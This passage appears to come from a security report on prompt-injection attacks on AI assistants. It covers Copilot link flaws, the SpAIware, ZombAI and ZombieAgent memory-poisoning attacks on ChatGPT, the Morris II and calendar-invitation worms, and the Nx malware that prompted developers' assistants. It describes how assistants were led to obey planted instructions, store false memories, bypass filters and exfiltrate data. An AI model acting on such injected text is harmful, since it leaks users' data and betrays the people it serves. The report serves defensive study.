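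Reprompt and SearchLeak used the same entry point. Reprompt didn't affect enterprise customers, as Varonis correctly said, but the feature it exploited also existed in the enterprise product. Microsoft fixed the consumer assistant in January 2026 and published its advisory for the enterprise search flaw almost five months later.

A fourth attack is stronger evidence for this because it hit Copilot Personal, the same product as Reprompt. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes how one click on a link could steal data through Copilot's own web requests. By then, a question carried in a link would normally appear in the input box and wait for the user to press Enter, but an undocumented setting in the link's address made it run automatically. Copilot revealed the setting after the researchers repeatedly asked it why automatic running was impossible. The attack could also read accounts the user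 had connected, such as Gmail, and a related flaw let a web page plant lasting instructions in Copilot's memory. United Nations University gives the attack's severity as 8.8.

Varonis reported CoSnitch in December 2025, before the Reprompt patch came out, so CoSnitch isn't proof that someone found a way around that patch. Microsoft had both reports when it fixed Reprompt, but it left CoSnitch, a similar route, open for another seven months, until 18 August 2026. The fix took about eight months, longer than EchoLeak's. Gruss had blamed EchoLeak's delay partly on the novelty of the problem, an explanation that fits CoSnitch less well. Varonis has seen no sign that anyone used CoSnitch in a real attack.

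STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, from October 2025. The flaw needed no click, has an official fix, and was also scored 9.3. The entry doesn't explain how the flaw worked, so it's unclear whether it shared a cause with EchoLeak. Copilot is also a popular target for researchers, and these cases don't show whether Microsoft does better or worse than its competitors.

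Lockheed's claim that one mitigation breaks the chain holds for each of these attacks individually. But a repair may cover only one notation for links or one Microsoft service, and an attacker can then switch to another. Two broader rules would have covered much more. If Microsoft had removed from its list every service that fetches addresses on request, EchoLeak would have needed a click and SearchLeak would have had no way to send data out. If every Copilot product had required the user's confirmation before running a prompt from a link, Reprompt, SearchLeak and the one-click part of CoSnitch would all have needed the victim to approve a strange instruction.

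Neither rule alone would have stopped all three leaks. The first does nothing about Reprompt or CoSnitch, where Copilot itself made the request and the browser's policy didn't apply, and the second does nothing about EchoLeak, which had no link to follow. Some users would also press Enter without reading, just as some follow links without checking them.

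## ChatGPT's memory as a lasting foothold, 2024 to 2026

Instructions planted in ChatGPT's memory can influence conversations that start weeks later. By comparison, the hostile email in EchoLeak took effect only when a question retrieved it, and Reprompt lasted for a single session. Johann Rehberger demonstrated two memory attacks in the autumn of 2024, and the security company Radware published a third, ZombieAgent, in January 2026.

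### What the memory feature stores

OpenAI launched ChatGPT's memory feature in April 2024. At first ChatGPT saved facts only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue, such as a user asking it to remember a trip to Singapore. *Dreaming*, OpenAI's June 2026 history of the feature, calls these "saved memories". In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process that automatically selects information to keep from past chats. In June 2026 it began replacing the list of saved items with a summary that the software continually updates.

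According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can now draw on past chats, saved memories, the user's standing instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region.

The older saved memories gave an attacker what Brodt and colleagues call retrieval-independent persistence. The newer system selects memories by their relevance to each answer, so a planted instruction may load less reliably in late 2026 than it did when researchers developed these attacks.

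### Why a false memory works like malware

An attacker who plants a false memory in ChatGPT needs to reach the context window only once, because ChatGPT's software puts the memory back into the context window in new conversations, much as an operating system relaunches a backdoor after a restart. The memory is only text, but the model may act on it with whatever tools it has.

Saving text to ChatGPT's memory also hides where it came from. Developers train models to distrust instructions in web pages, but Microsoft (2026) points out that once an assistant has saved those instructions, it treats them as the user's own preferences. A model could therefore follow a planted memory because it correctly ranks its user above a web page.

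The comparison with malware has limits. A false memory does nothing until the victim uses ChatGPT, and it can do only what ChatGPT can do.

### SpAIware: a leak that followed the user

In April 2023 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that ChatGPT could leak data through image URLs. OpenAI responded in December 2023 with a check called url_safe, which told the app whether a link or image was safe to display. But the check ran inside the app, and OpenAI had added it only to the web version. The iPhone app remained vulnerable, and the new Android and macOS apps released in 2024 had the same gap, according to Rehberger's own report, Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*.

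Memory made ChatGPT's earlier image leak more serious. In May 2024 Rehberger reported to OpenAI that hostile content could make ChatGPT save false memories. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* examined connected apps, uploaded documents and web browsing as routes for doing this. OpenAI closed Rehberger's report as a model safety issue, not a security concern. In June he sent OpenAI a demonstration that combined false memories with the image leak.

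The victim asked the macOS app to look at a hostile web page or document. Text in the page or document made ChatGPT save a memory with instructions to add an image, which could be invisible, to its answers and put the conversation in the image's address. From then on, the app sent Rehberger's server everything the victim typed and everything ChatGPT replied, even in new chats.

Three controls failed. The model followed instructions in text from a stranger, ChatGPT saved the memory without the user's approval, and the app displayed an image from an unknown server. Brodt and colleagues divide the attack into four stages: initial access, privilege escalation (because the page overrode ChatGPT's normal instructions), persistence, and actions on objective.

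OpenAI fixed the macOS app in September 2024, 17 months after Rehberger first reported the image leak. The fix addressed only the leaking of data. Rehberger wrote that a website could still store memories of its choosing and that url_safe still let some information through. A false memory could therefore still mislead the user, and it could leak data again if someone found another way to send it out.

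### ZombAI: new orders from a public page

Rehberger found another way to get data out within weeks. He reported ZombAI to OpenAI in early October 2024 and later presented it at the Black Hat Europe security conference.

SpAIware's memory always did the same thing, but in ZombAI, described in Embrace The Red's *AI Domination*, the memory told ChatGPT to visit a GitHub page and follow the instructions there. The infection also began on GitHub, when the victim asked ChatGPT to read a page. Rehberger had planned for ChatGPT to check for instructions once a day, but for the demonstration he had it check at the start of a conversation. Because ChatGPT kept copies of pages it had already read, he put each new instruction on a new page.

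One order changed the user's name in ChatGPT's memory. Another had ChatGPT generate a picture of the user, which reflected false details that earlier orders had planted, including an age of 102. None of this required the victim to visit another hostile page.

Stealing data took more work. The url_safe check trusted GitHub, so ChatGPT could fetch instructions from it, but Rehberger couldn't read data ChatGPT sent there because he had no access to GitHub's server logs. He needed a trusted site that shows its customers the requests they receive, and found several, including a cloud storage service. The EchoLeak attack later got past Microsoft's list of approved servers in a similar way. Outsiders can use reputable services too, so a site's reputation is a poor guide to who will receive the data.

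ZombAI added a fifth stage, command and control, to SpAIware's four. Brodt and colleagues call it the first command channel to run entirely through prompts. (The similarly named ZombAIs, an attack on Anthropic's Claude, relied on conventional malware.) Greshake (2023), in *Compromising LLMs*, had already presented slides on fetching instructions from a server, infecting a model's memory and building networks of hijacked models. Rehberger made the idea work through ChatGPT's own memory feature.

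He recommended that OpenAI ask users before saving a memory, close the gaps in url_safe, and stop ChatGPT from using tools automatically once a chat contains untrusted content. His report doesn't record a fix.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes a stricter check than a list of trusted sites. ChatGPT may fetch an address automatically only if that exact address already appears in an index of the public web, which OpenAI builds without access to anyone's conversations. An address containing someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index. If an address is not in the index, ChatGPT has to look elsewhere, or the user sees a warning.

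This check should make ZombAI's theft much harder. It hinders the command channel less, because a page of orders contains no private data and can be public. An attacker who posted a new page for each order might have to wait until the index included it. But OpenAI says the check doesn't make a page's content trustworthy.

### The web route a year later

By 2025, OpenAI had separated web browsing from memory. ChatGPT passed web pages to a second model, SearchGPT, which couldn't access the user's memories. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT “Command Memories” Injection via SearchGPT* reports that the security company's researchers still planted memories, using hostile text on sites where the public can post, such as blogs with comment sections. The planted memories could then help steal the user's other memories. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity and listed it as unpatched.

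Tenable's *HackedGPT* found that attackers could still steal private data from memories and chat history when ChatGPT ran on GPT-5, then OpenAI's latest model. The route that Rehberger reported in May 2024 remained open despite the better model and a separate browsing model.

### ZombieAgent: email, files and further spread

By the time Radware reported ZombieAgent to OpenAI on 26 September 2025, users could connect ChatGPT to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, GitHub and other services, which gave attackers more data to steal and more places to leave instructions. OpenAI had also added restrictions. ChatGPT could open a web address only as written, without adding data to it. It couldn't use memory in a chat after using a connected service there, and it couldn't open an attacker's address that came from memory.

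Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes several versions of the attack. In the zero-click version, the attacker sends an email, and the victim later asks ChatGPT to do something with their inbox. ChatGPT reads the email, follows its instructions and sends private data to the attacker. OpenAI's first restriction limited what a web address could contain. Radware got past it by supplying ready-made addresses and having ChatGPT reveal the data through which ones it opened. Radware told OpenAI that an improved version succeeded every time, but did not say how many times it had tried.

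This was a one-time theft. To get a lasting foothold, Radware put instructions in a file and relied on the victim to share it with ChatGPT. OpenAI's rule stopped ChatGPT from using memory after a connected service in the same chat, but it allowed the reverse order. The file planted two instructions in memory. The first was to find a particular email and follow the instructions in it before answering the user, and the second was to save any sensitive information the user mentioned.

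The web addresses were in the email, so ChatGPT didn't have to open one from its memory. This arrangement might also have given the attacker a command channel, since a later email could have contained different instructions. Radware doesn't describe trying this, and Brodt and colleagues don't attribute command and control to ZombieAgent.

Radware also changed a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give harmful advice. Attacks like this don't need to send data out, so better checks on web addresses wouldn't stop them.

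In the version that spreads, ChatGPT leaks email addresses from the user's inbox, and the attacker's server sends the same hostile email to each address. Brodt and colleagues classify this as self-replication, although ChatGPT doesn't send the new emails itself.

The three attacks reached these stages:

| Promptware stage | SpAIware | ZombAI | ZombieAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Web page or document | Public GitHub page | Email or shared file |
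| Privilege escalation | Overrode ChatGPT's instructions | Overrode ChatGPT's instructions | Got around OpenAI's restrictions |
| Reconnaissance | – | – | – |
| Persistence | Saved memory | Saved memory | Saved memory (file version) |
| Command and control | – | Orders on GitHub | – |
| Lateral movement | – | – | Emails to the victim's contacts (email version) |
| Actions on objective | Leaked conversations | Changed memories, used tools, leaked data | Leaked mail, files and conversations |

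ZombieAgent's five stages come from different versions of the attack. Planting the memory required a shared file, while the version that spreads started with an email that didn't change memory. In its press release, Radware (2026) says a single email could start a worm-like campaign. That is consistent with the version that spreads, but in Radware's technical report, an email alone didn't produce the lasting foothold.

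OpenAI fixed the vulnerability on 16 December 2025, almost twelve weeks after the report. Ars Technica's *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack* explains that ChatGPT would now open a link from an email only if the link appeared in a well-known public index or the user had supplied it directly. This blocks Radware's ready-made addresses but doesn't stop a shared file from changing what ChatGPT remembers.

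### Advertisers as memory poisoners

SpAIware, ZombAI and ZombieAgent were researchers' demonstrations, but ordinary companies have also tried to poison assistants' memories. Over 60 days, Microsoft looked at links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 different prompts from 31 companies meant to plant promotional memories. The companies were in industries including health, finance and legal services, and one prompt involved a security vendor.

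The companies typically hid the prompts behind buttons offering an AI summary of a page. Clicking one opened the reader's assistant with a request already filled in, telling it to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. As in Reprompt, the assistant received the attacker's text as if the user had typed it. Free software made these buttons easy to add to a website.

None of these prompts tried to steal data, and Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and Microsoft could no longer reproduce several behaviours previously reported in Copilot. The cases are still good evidence that memory poisoning is easy and attractive enough for legitimate businesses to try.

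They could also help more hostile attackers. Many of the sites had comment sections or forums, and Microsoft warns that an assistant told to trust a whole site may also trust whatever strangers post there.

### The foothold compared with a backdoor

A saved memory has no expiry date. ChatGPT stores it with the account, so wiping an infected laptop, which would remove most backdoors, would leave the memory in place. But a prompt can stop working when the model changes. Rehberger's injection for SpAIware stopped working in July 2024, and he had to find a new one. An update to the summary that OpenAI introduced in 2026 might also drop or reword a planted instruction.

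Users can look through their ChatGPT memories, which is easier than finding a hidden program, but they have to think to do it, and a company's security team may see nothing. Radware says that ZombieAgent's theft ran entirely on OpenAI's servers, so it left no logs on the victim's computer and sent no traffic through the company's network. SpAIware was easier to detect because the victim's own app requested the image, and network monitoring could have detected the unfamiliar server. Neither attack gives antivirus software a file to scan.

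Users can also see less of ChatGPT's memory than before. The old list showed each saved item, but OpenAI says the new summary may leave out details that ChatGPT can still use. The Sources feature partly makes up for this by showing which chats, memories, files or emails contributed to an answer, though it may not show them all.

Users can delete a saved memory in a few clicks. Deleting the chat it came from does not remove it, as OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* explained when the feature was new. The current help page advises users who want to remove the information to delete the memory, the original chat and any other source, such as a stored file.

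The original chat matters more now that ChatGPT builds memories from past conversations. If a user turns memory off and later turns it on again, ChatGPT may create new memories from the chats that remain. A hostile instruction in one of those chats might re-enter memory this way. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days, so a victim who wants an investigation should probably ask for one quickly.

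### Memory and its protections in late 2026

*Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (OpenAI, 2026) says that most of the attacks OpenAI knows of that try to get data out of ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. If the model is fooled, a safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when information from the conversation is about to be sent to an outsider. ChatGPT then either shows the user what it would send and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request.

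The controls on what enters memory look weaker. ChatGPT can still save what it considers useful without an explicit request, so OpenAI doesn't seem to have adopted Rehberger's advice to always ask the user first. Memory is also less clearly separated from connected services. In 2025 a chat that used Gmail couldn't then use memory, but OpenAI's help page now lists Gmail among the sources that memory can draw on. The page doesn't explain how OpenAI keeps hostile instructions in those emails from influencing what ChatGPT remembers.

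Users can turn memory off or use temporary chats, which never create or update memories. A temporary chat can still read existing memories, including planted ones, unless the user chooses the unpersonalised option at the start. OpenAI leaves the new memory system off by default in its healthcare product and in enterprise workspaces set up for regulated data, where administrators can enable it.

People who handle sensitive data can also turn on a setting described in *Lockdown Mode*, an OpenAI help page from early December 2026. The setting limits web browsing to stored copies of pages, stops ChatGPT from fetching images from the web, and disables agent mode. On personal accounts it also restricts connected apps. These limits would have blocked SpAIware's image requests and should make ZombieAgent's web requests much harder. OpenAI warns that some risk remains, especially through apps that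 a company's administrators have allowed.

Lockdown Mode doesn't change memory or prevent injections. A false memory could still distort ChatGPT's answers while the setting is on. Users can also switch it off for a single chat, and any memory an attacker had planted earlier would still be available in that chat.

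## Attacks that spread through email and calendars

In the version of ZombieAgent that spreads, the attacker's server had to send each new email. Morris II needs no server, because the victims' own assistants copy the hostile text into the emails they write. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024), in *Here Comes The AI Worm*, named it after the Morris worm, malware that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet in 1988. The researchers ran Morris II only in the lab, on an email assistant they had written themselves, to avoid releasing a worm.

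### How a message gets itself copied

The attacker in this threat model can only send an email. They don't know which model the recipient's assistant uses, how its retrieval works or what is in the mailbox. The target is any assistant that stores incoming email in a searchable database and consults it when helping the user write. Cohen and colleagues argue that the email features of Microsoft Copilot and Google's Gemini fit this description.

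The hostile text has three parts: a jailbreak (j), an instruction to copy the text (r) and an instruction to do harm (m). It counts as self-replicating if, for a model G,

G(pre₁ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ suf₁) → pre₂ ‖ j ‖ r ‖ m ‖ p₂ ‖ suf₂

‖ joins pieces of text, pre and suf are harmless text before and after, and p₂ is the result of the harmful instruction. The model outputs the three hostile parts unchanged, so one assistant's output can serve as the next assistant's input.

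Suppose an employee receives such an email and the assistant stores it. Later a colleague writes about something else, and the employee asks the assistant to draft a reply. The assistant retrieves the hostile email along with some genuine ones. The model writes a normal reply, then adds private details from the other emails and a copy of the hostile text. The employee sends the reply, and the colleague's assistant stores it, which spreads the worm to the colleague's mailbox.

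The stolen private information goes to the victim's own correspondents rather than the attacker, because the hostile text changes what an email contains but the email software sets who receives it. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe the aim as embarrassing people, or spreading spam and propaganda. An attacker who wrote to an infected user and got an AI-assisted reply would presumably also receive some of the data.

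Håkon Måløy, a Norwegian data scientist, later found a flaw of that last kind in a commercial product, Copilot in Outlook. Hidden instructions in an outside email could make Copilot insert internal material into a reply to the attacker, according to iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm*. Microsoft's fix for the flaw, CVE-2026-55145, works only if the customer has turned on a setting that marks outside senders.

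### What the tests measured

The researchers used real emails from the bankrupt energy company Enron. For each of 20 employees, they built a database of 50 received and 50 sent emails and added the hostile email. The assistant, which ran on Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote 3,000 emails: 1,000 from a subject line alone, 1,000 by expanding a short draft, and 1,000 in reply to a message.

In one test, the worm passed along a chain of 20 employees, in 50 different orders. The researchers made sure that each assistant had the hostile email in its context window. Up to the 11th step, more than 90% of the emails contained an exact copy of the worm and some private data. By the 20th step, the rate was between 40% and 80%, depending on how many emails the assistant had in context. With ten emails in context, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept copying almost perfectly, while Gemini 1.5 Pro fell to 64%. Companies have since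 replaced all of these models, and newer ones resist injection much better.

Retrieval was the weaker step. When the assistant fetched 20 emails, about 20% of its replies and expanded drafts contained both the private data and a copy of the worm. The rate was lower when the assistant had only a subject line to work from. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the worm reaches a new assistant once every five emails.

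That figure depends heavily on the size of the mailbox. Twenty emails were about a fifth of each database, so chance alone would have retrieved the worm about a fifth of the time. Since copying rarely failed, retrieval can't have found the worm much more often than that. A separate test supports this. When the assistant fetched 70% of the database, it found a hostile email that opened with a description of Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that opened with congratulations only 19.5% of the time. A real mailbox may hold many thousands of emails, so the worm would need to match the user's subject much better than it did here. The EchoLeak attack addressed this problem by covering many subjects in one long email.

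The stolen data was also partly wrong. In a test that asked only for email addresses, 26% of the addresses in the output appeared nowhere in the ten emails the model had read, and the share rose to 37% with 100 emails. The model often made up an address from a person's name.

The tests involved no people, and the software treated every draft as sent. The authors acknowledge that anyone who read a draft would see the leaked data, even if the attacker hid the instructions. Their term "zero-click" therefore suits an assistant that sends its own replies better than one whose user checks them first. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (August 2026) adds that the attack is "zero click" only if the application stores, retrieves and processes the email automatically.

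### From one victim to many

In an ordinary email attack, the number of victims grows in proportion to the number of emails the attacker sends. If 1% of the emails succeed, a thousand produce about ten victims, and another thousand produce about ten more.

For a worm, the important number is how many new victims each victim produces, which can be written as

R = n × s × q

where n is the number of people the victim writes to with the assistant's help while the hostile email is in the mailbox, s is the chance that any one of those emails carries the worm, and q is the share of recipients whose own assistants would store and obey it. With the laboratory's figure of s = 0.2, ten recipients and q = 1, each victim produces two more. After ten rounds, a single hostile email has reached 2,047 people. The attacker's work ended with the first email.

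If only a quarter of the recipients use a vulnerable assistant, R falls to 0.5, and the outbreak dies out after about two victims on average. So the same hostile text could do almost nothing one year and spread widely in a later one, just because more people had started using assistants for their email.

*Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), the version of the paper published at the computer security conference CCS, gives a much higher figure. It renames the worm RAGworm and reports that each infected client compromised 20 new ones within one to three days. At that rate, three rounds would add 8,420 victims in at most nine days. Real growth would slow sooner, because colleagues write to the same people and the worm can't usefully infect someone twice.

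The emails also become more believable as the attack spreads. The first comes from a stranger, but every later one comes from someone the recipient knows and concerns real business. Letting the assistant store email only from known senders would protect a company against the first email but not the later ones.

### Looking for copies

A worm of this kind has to repeat itself, so the researchers built a detector, the Virtual Donkey, that looks for repetition. It compares each email the model writes with the emails the model has just read, using three standard measures of text overlap. A small statistical program takes the highest score on each measure and decides whether to warn the user. The detector is fast and cheap to run because it needs no second call to a language model.

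They trained it on Enron emails, half of them written with the worm in view. On similar emails it caught every worm, with false alarms on 1.5% of harmless ones, or about one in 66. They then tried it on attacks and emails it had not been trained on:

| Test | Worms caught | False alarms | False alarms if it must catch every worm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the training data | 100% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
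| Worm that imitates a cowboy | 100% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| Worm that adds a phishing link | 99.3% | 1.3% | 82.2% |
| Worm that advertises a shop | 99.9% | 1.6% | 87.7% |
| 20 unfamiliar jailbreaks | 98.8% | 2.6% | 48.6% |
| Hillary Clinton's emails in place of Enron's | 93.6% | 12.3% | 86.4% |

The middle columns use the program's standard setting. The figures in the last column come from the paper's appendix and are much worse than the 1.5% in its abstract. Cohen and colleagues write that perfect detection is essential. By that standard, the detector fails on most unfamiliar data because it would flag about half or more of all harmless emails.

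But an imperfect detector can still stop an outbreak if it brings R below 1. If each victim would otherwise infect 20 others, the detector has to catch more than 95% of the copies, assuming users heed the warnings. The standard setting does this in every row except the last, where R would be about 1.3 and the outbreak would still grow slowly.

Whether users would heed the warnings is less certain. Someone who writes 20 emails a day with an assistant would see a false warning roughly every three days at the 1.5% rate, and more than two a day at 12.3%. Since worms are rare, nearly every warning would be false.

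The evaluation also didn't include attackers who knew how the detector worked. Such an attacker could write a worm that told the model to reword the instructions each time, which would leave less overlap to measure.

### A calendar invitation that opened other apps

Two of the same researchers then attacked a product in public use. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, tested Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant, using only their own accounts. The attacker needs the victim's email address and sends an email, a shared file or, in most tests, a calendar invitation with instructions in its title.

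A calendar setting determines whether invitations appear from everyone, only from known senders, or only after the user replies to the email. The authors expect most people to keep the default. Limiting invitations to known senders would not block some plausible attackers, such as a jealous spouse or a former colleague.

Nothing happens until the victim asks the assistant about upcoming meetings. The paper calls this a "1/2-click" attack, halfway between needing a click and needing none, because people ask such questions several times a day.

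Gemini uses one main model that plans the work and calls on agents for Gmail, Calendar, smart-home devices and the phone's own functions. To contain attacks, Google had prevented agents from starting each other and kept each agent's working context private. But each agent's output went to the main model, and the Calendar agent's output included event titles. The main model was allowed to start other agents, and the hostile title used delayed tool invocation to make it do so when the user thanked the assistant for reading out the calendar.

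Through the phone agent, the attack could reach apps outside the assistant. It opened Zoom and streamed the victim's video into the attacker's meeting. It also opened the browser at an address containing the titles of six of the victim's meetings, which sent the titles to the attacker's server. Another test sent an email's subject line the same way. These attacks worked only on Android, which lets the assistant launch other apps.

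### How the study scored the risk

The authors adapted a method that carmakers use to assess the risk of hacking, from the standard ISO/SAE 21434. They rated each attack's impact on the victim's money, daily life, safety and privacy, and kept only the highest of the four ratings. For likelihood, they gave each attack zero to three points on six factors and took the average. The usual calendar attack scored as follows:

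| Factor | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 | A laptop is enough |
| Expertise | 2 | Needs a graduate's computing skills |
| Window of opportunity | 3 | Possible at any time |
| Knowledge of the target | 2 | Needs an email address |
| Preparation | 3 | Less than a day |
| Action by the victim | 2 | A frequent, ordinary request |

The average is 2.5, and anything from 2.4 up counts as "very likely". Combining likelihood with impact gave these results:

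| How the attack works | Scenarios and risk |
|---|---|
| Affects the current conversation | Phishing: very high. Offensive speech: high. Spam: medium |
| Plants a false memory | Disinformation: low |
| Misuses the Calendar agent | Adding or deleting events: medium |
| Starts another agent | Opening windows: critical. Turning on a boiler: high. Switching lights: high |
| Opens other apps | Zoom video, email theft and a worm: critical. Theft of meeting titles: very high. Locating the victim: high. Downloading a file: medium |

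The paper's main finding is that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, but its list gives ten out of 14, which is 71%. The 73% figure fits if the Zoom attack, which was run in two ways, counts twice, making 11 out of 15.

The paper also refers to 14 demonstrated attacks, but its text describes running only 11. For the other three, the evidence that phishing would work is the spam test, the evidence for disinformation is someone else's earlier demonstration, and the worm is described but not built. The worm would spread through the attacker's server, as ZombieAgent later did. Unlike Morris II, it would give the attacker the stolen data, but defenders could stop it by shutting down the server.

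The likelihood score mostly measures how easy an attack is to attempt. None of its six factors measures how often the attack works or whether anyone would bother to try it. The scores are therefore better for ranking the 14 scenarios than for estimating how many people will become victims.

The researchers then rescored every scenario as if Google had adopted five defences they proposed, including isolating agents from each other and asking the user to confirm risky actions. They judged that an attacker would then need specialist knowledge of AI, a cluster of expensive processors, inside knowledge of the defences and months of preparation. The average likelihood score fell to 1.17, just under the 1.2 limit for "unlikely", and no scenario remained above medium risk. One more point on any factor would have made the attacks "moderately likely" and returned the worst of them to high risk. The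 lower scores reflect the researchers' judgement of how hard the attacks would be, rather than a new round of attacks.

### Google's response

Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google asked for 90 days to fix them, met the researchers in March, and sent a statement for the paper on 26 June. By then it had added or improved three defences: asking users to confirm sensitive actions, removing suspicious web addresses, and running a classifier that looked for hostile instructions in content the assistant read. Google said it had rerun the paper's attacks with many variations and that the defences held.

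Asking users to confirm actions would have stopped the window and Zoom attacks, if users read what they were approving. It helps less against offensive speech or spam, where the assistant only has to talk, so stopping those depends on the classifier. Google understated the attacks by calling them "theoretical" in its statement, since the researchers had run most of them on its live products. The paper doesn't include an independent test of the fixes.

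### Two kinds of lateral movement

Morris II moves between users, and the calendar attack moves between applications on one phone. Brodt and colleagues find the same five promptware stages in both:

| Stage | Morris II | Control that failed or was missing | Calendar attack through Zoom | Control that failed or was missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Retrieval fetched the email | Filter on stored email | Assistant read the invitation's title | Filter on calendar content |
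| Privilege escalation | Jailbreak | Model's training | Instructions waited for the user's reply | Limits on starting agents |
| Persistence | Email stayed in the database | Removal of hostile email | Invitation stayed in the calendar | Removal of hostile invitations |
| Lateral movement | Drafts carried copies to other users | Check on outgoing text | Assistant opened Zoom | User's confirmation |
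| Actions on objective | Correspondents received private data | User's review of the draft | Attacker saw the victim's video | User's confirmation |

An attack that moves between applications can take more from one victim, but it is limited to the apps on the phone and their permissions, and the attacker still has to send each new victim an invitation. An attack that spreads between users isn't limited in this way, though each victim may lose less. An attack that did both would be worse than either. The worm proposed in the calendar study, which was not built, would do both by taking data out through the browser and then spreading to the victim's contacts.

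The difference also affects who can intervene. Google or the phone's owner can restrict which apps an assistant opens. A user can do little about a colleague's infected assistant, which may run on another company's software, so they have to rely on their own assistant to resist the email it sends.

### What has appeared since

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes Morris II as proof that such a worm is feasible, not as one seen on public email systems. Researchers have since made self-copying prompts work in more realistic settings. AgentHopper, a demonstration included in Brodt and colleagues' review, spreads between AI coding assistants through shared code repositories.

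*Context Collapse, Part 3* (Måløy, 2026) describes an attack on Copilot for Word that is the closest thing to Morris II in a commercial product. A document with hidden instructions makes Copilot change the report it is drafting and copy the instructions into it. If a colleague uses that report as a source for another one, the instructions spread to the new report, even if the original document is gone. In Måløy's test, the attack halved the financial figures in each report but didn't steal data.

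Måløy reported the attack to Microsoft on 6 March 2026. In April a new editing feature blocked his original wording, but he got past it by rewording the prompt. On 14 July Microsoft moved the product to a newer model, GPT-5.5, and the next day he made the attack work on the even newer GPT-5.6. It still worked when he published on 28 July, 144 days after his report. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) points out that the worm can't spread by itself, since someone must use an infected document in Copilot at each step. The article mentions no real attacks.

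In June 2026, OpenAI found self-copying prompt injections while training GPT-5.6 against attacks invented by GPT-Red, its automated attacker. CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), a Chinese trade report on OpenAI's announcement, describes examples that spread through email, files and Slack messages. In the simplest, the email disguised the copying as an ordinary request about how to format the reply. Such an attack may therefore not need a jailbreak, and a detector that looks for text shared between emails might struggle, because people often quote each other's emails.

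OpenAI disclosed this on 25 September and had seen no sign of such an attack outside its training environments. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, likewise reports no effects beyond simulated tool calls. OpenAI has made self-copying one of GPT-Red's goals so that future models are exposed to these attacks in training.

Another kind of "AI worm" spreads without any assistant on the victim's side. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, built a program that uses a language model to work out how to break into each machine it reaches. In 15 week-long laboratory runs on an isolated network of 33 machines, it spread to about 20 on average, according to Help Net Security's *Autonomous AI-driven worm can reason its way through corporate networks* (2026). The worm runs its model on the computers it has taken over,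 so making assistants resistant to injection wouldn't slow it down.

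## The Nx package theft of August 2025, where malware used the victim's own assistant

In August 2025, thieves used AI assistants that their victims had already installed, whereas the worm that Guan and colleagues built brought its own language model. The thieves put malware into Nx, a free tool that software teams use to build and test large projects. The malware prompted any AI assistant it found on a developer's machine to search for sensitive files. Researchers built EchoLeak, ZombieAgent and Morris II as demonstrations, but this was a real theft with well over a thousand victims. Strumpflohner writes in *S1ngularity*, the Nx project's post-mortem, that people install Nx about six million times a week.

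### How the thieves got into the packages

Developers download Nx from npm, a public registry of shared code. Publishing a new version requires a token, which works like a password. Nx kept its token on GitHub, where an automated job used it to release new versions.

On 21 August the project added another automated job, which checked the titles of pull requests (changes that anyone can propose to the code). The job passed each title to a command line, so any commands in a title would run. This is command injection, one of the older attacks that Brodt and colleagues compare with prompt injection. Someone pointed out the mistake on X that evening, and the project removed the job the next day, but some old branches (separate copies of the code) still contained it.

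The attacker opened a pull request against one of those branches. The commands in its title started the release job with an altered script, which sent the npm token to an outside address. The token alone was enough to publish, because npm didn't require a second login step for these packages.

Most of the times below come from the project's own advisory, which OSV's *MAL-2025-41436* (2025) reproduces. The last three rows come from the security companies GitGuardian (2025) and Wiz (*s1ngularity's Aftermath*).

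| US Eastern time | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 August, 4:31 p.m. | Nx adds the flawed job |
| 22 August, 3:45 p.m. | Nx removes it from the main branch |
| 24 August, about 5 p.m. | The attacker uses an old branch to steal the npm token |
| 26 August, 6:32 p.m. | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 26 August, 8:30 p.m. | A user raises the alarm on GitHub |
| 26 August, 8:37 p.m. | The attacker publishes the last malicious versions |
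| 26 August, 9:58 p.m. | An Nx team member notices the alarm |
| 26 August, 10:44 p.m. | npm removes most of the malicious versions |
| 27 August, 5:05 a.m. | GitHub starts hiding the stolen data |
| 27 August, 6:20 a.m. | npm removes the remaining malicious versions |
| 28 August | A second wave of thefts begins |
| 29 to 30 August | GitHub cancels most of the stolen GitHub tokens |
| 31 August | A third wave hits one organisation |

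The malicious versions lacked provenance, a signed record of where a package was built. Its absence helped Nx's staff work out that the packages hadn't come from their release system, but npm let people install them anyway.

Nx has since stopped publishing with tokens, and a person must now approve each release with a second login step. Outside contributors also need approval to start automated jobs. *CVE-2025-10894*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE), rates the incident 9.6 out of 10 for severity.

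### What the malware took and where it went

McCarty (2025), in *Analysing the AI used in the Nx Attack*, counted 19 malicious versions of eight packages, each containing a script that ran automatically on installation. Nx Console, an add-on for a popular code editor, downloaded the latest Nx to check its version number, so some victims ran the malware just by opening the editor, without choosing to install Nx.

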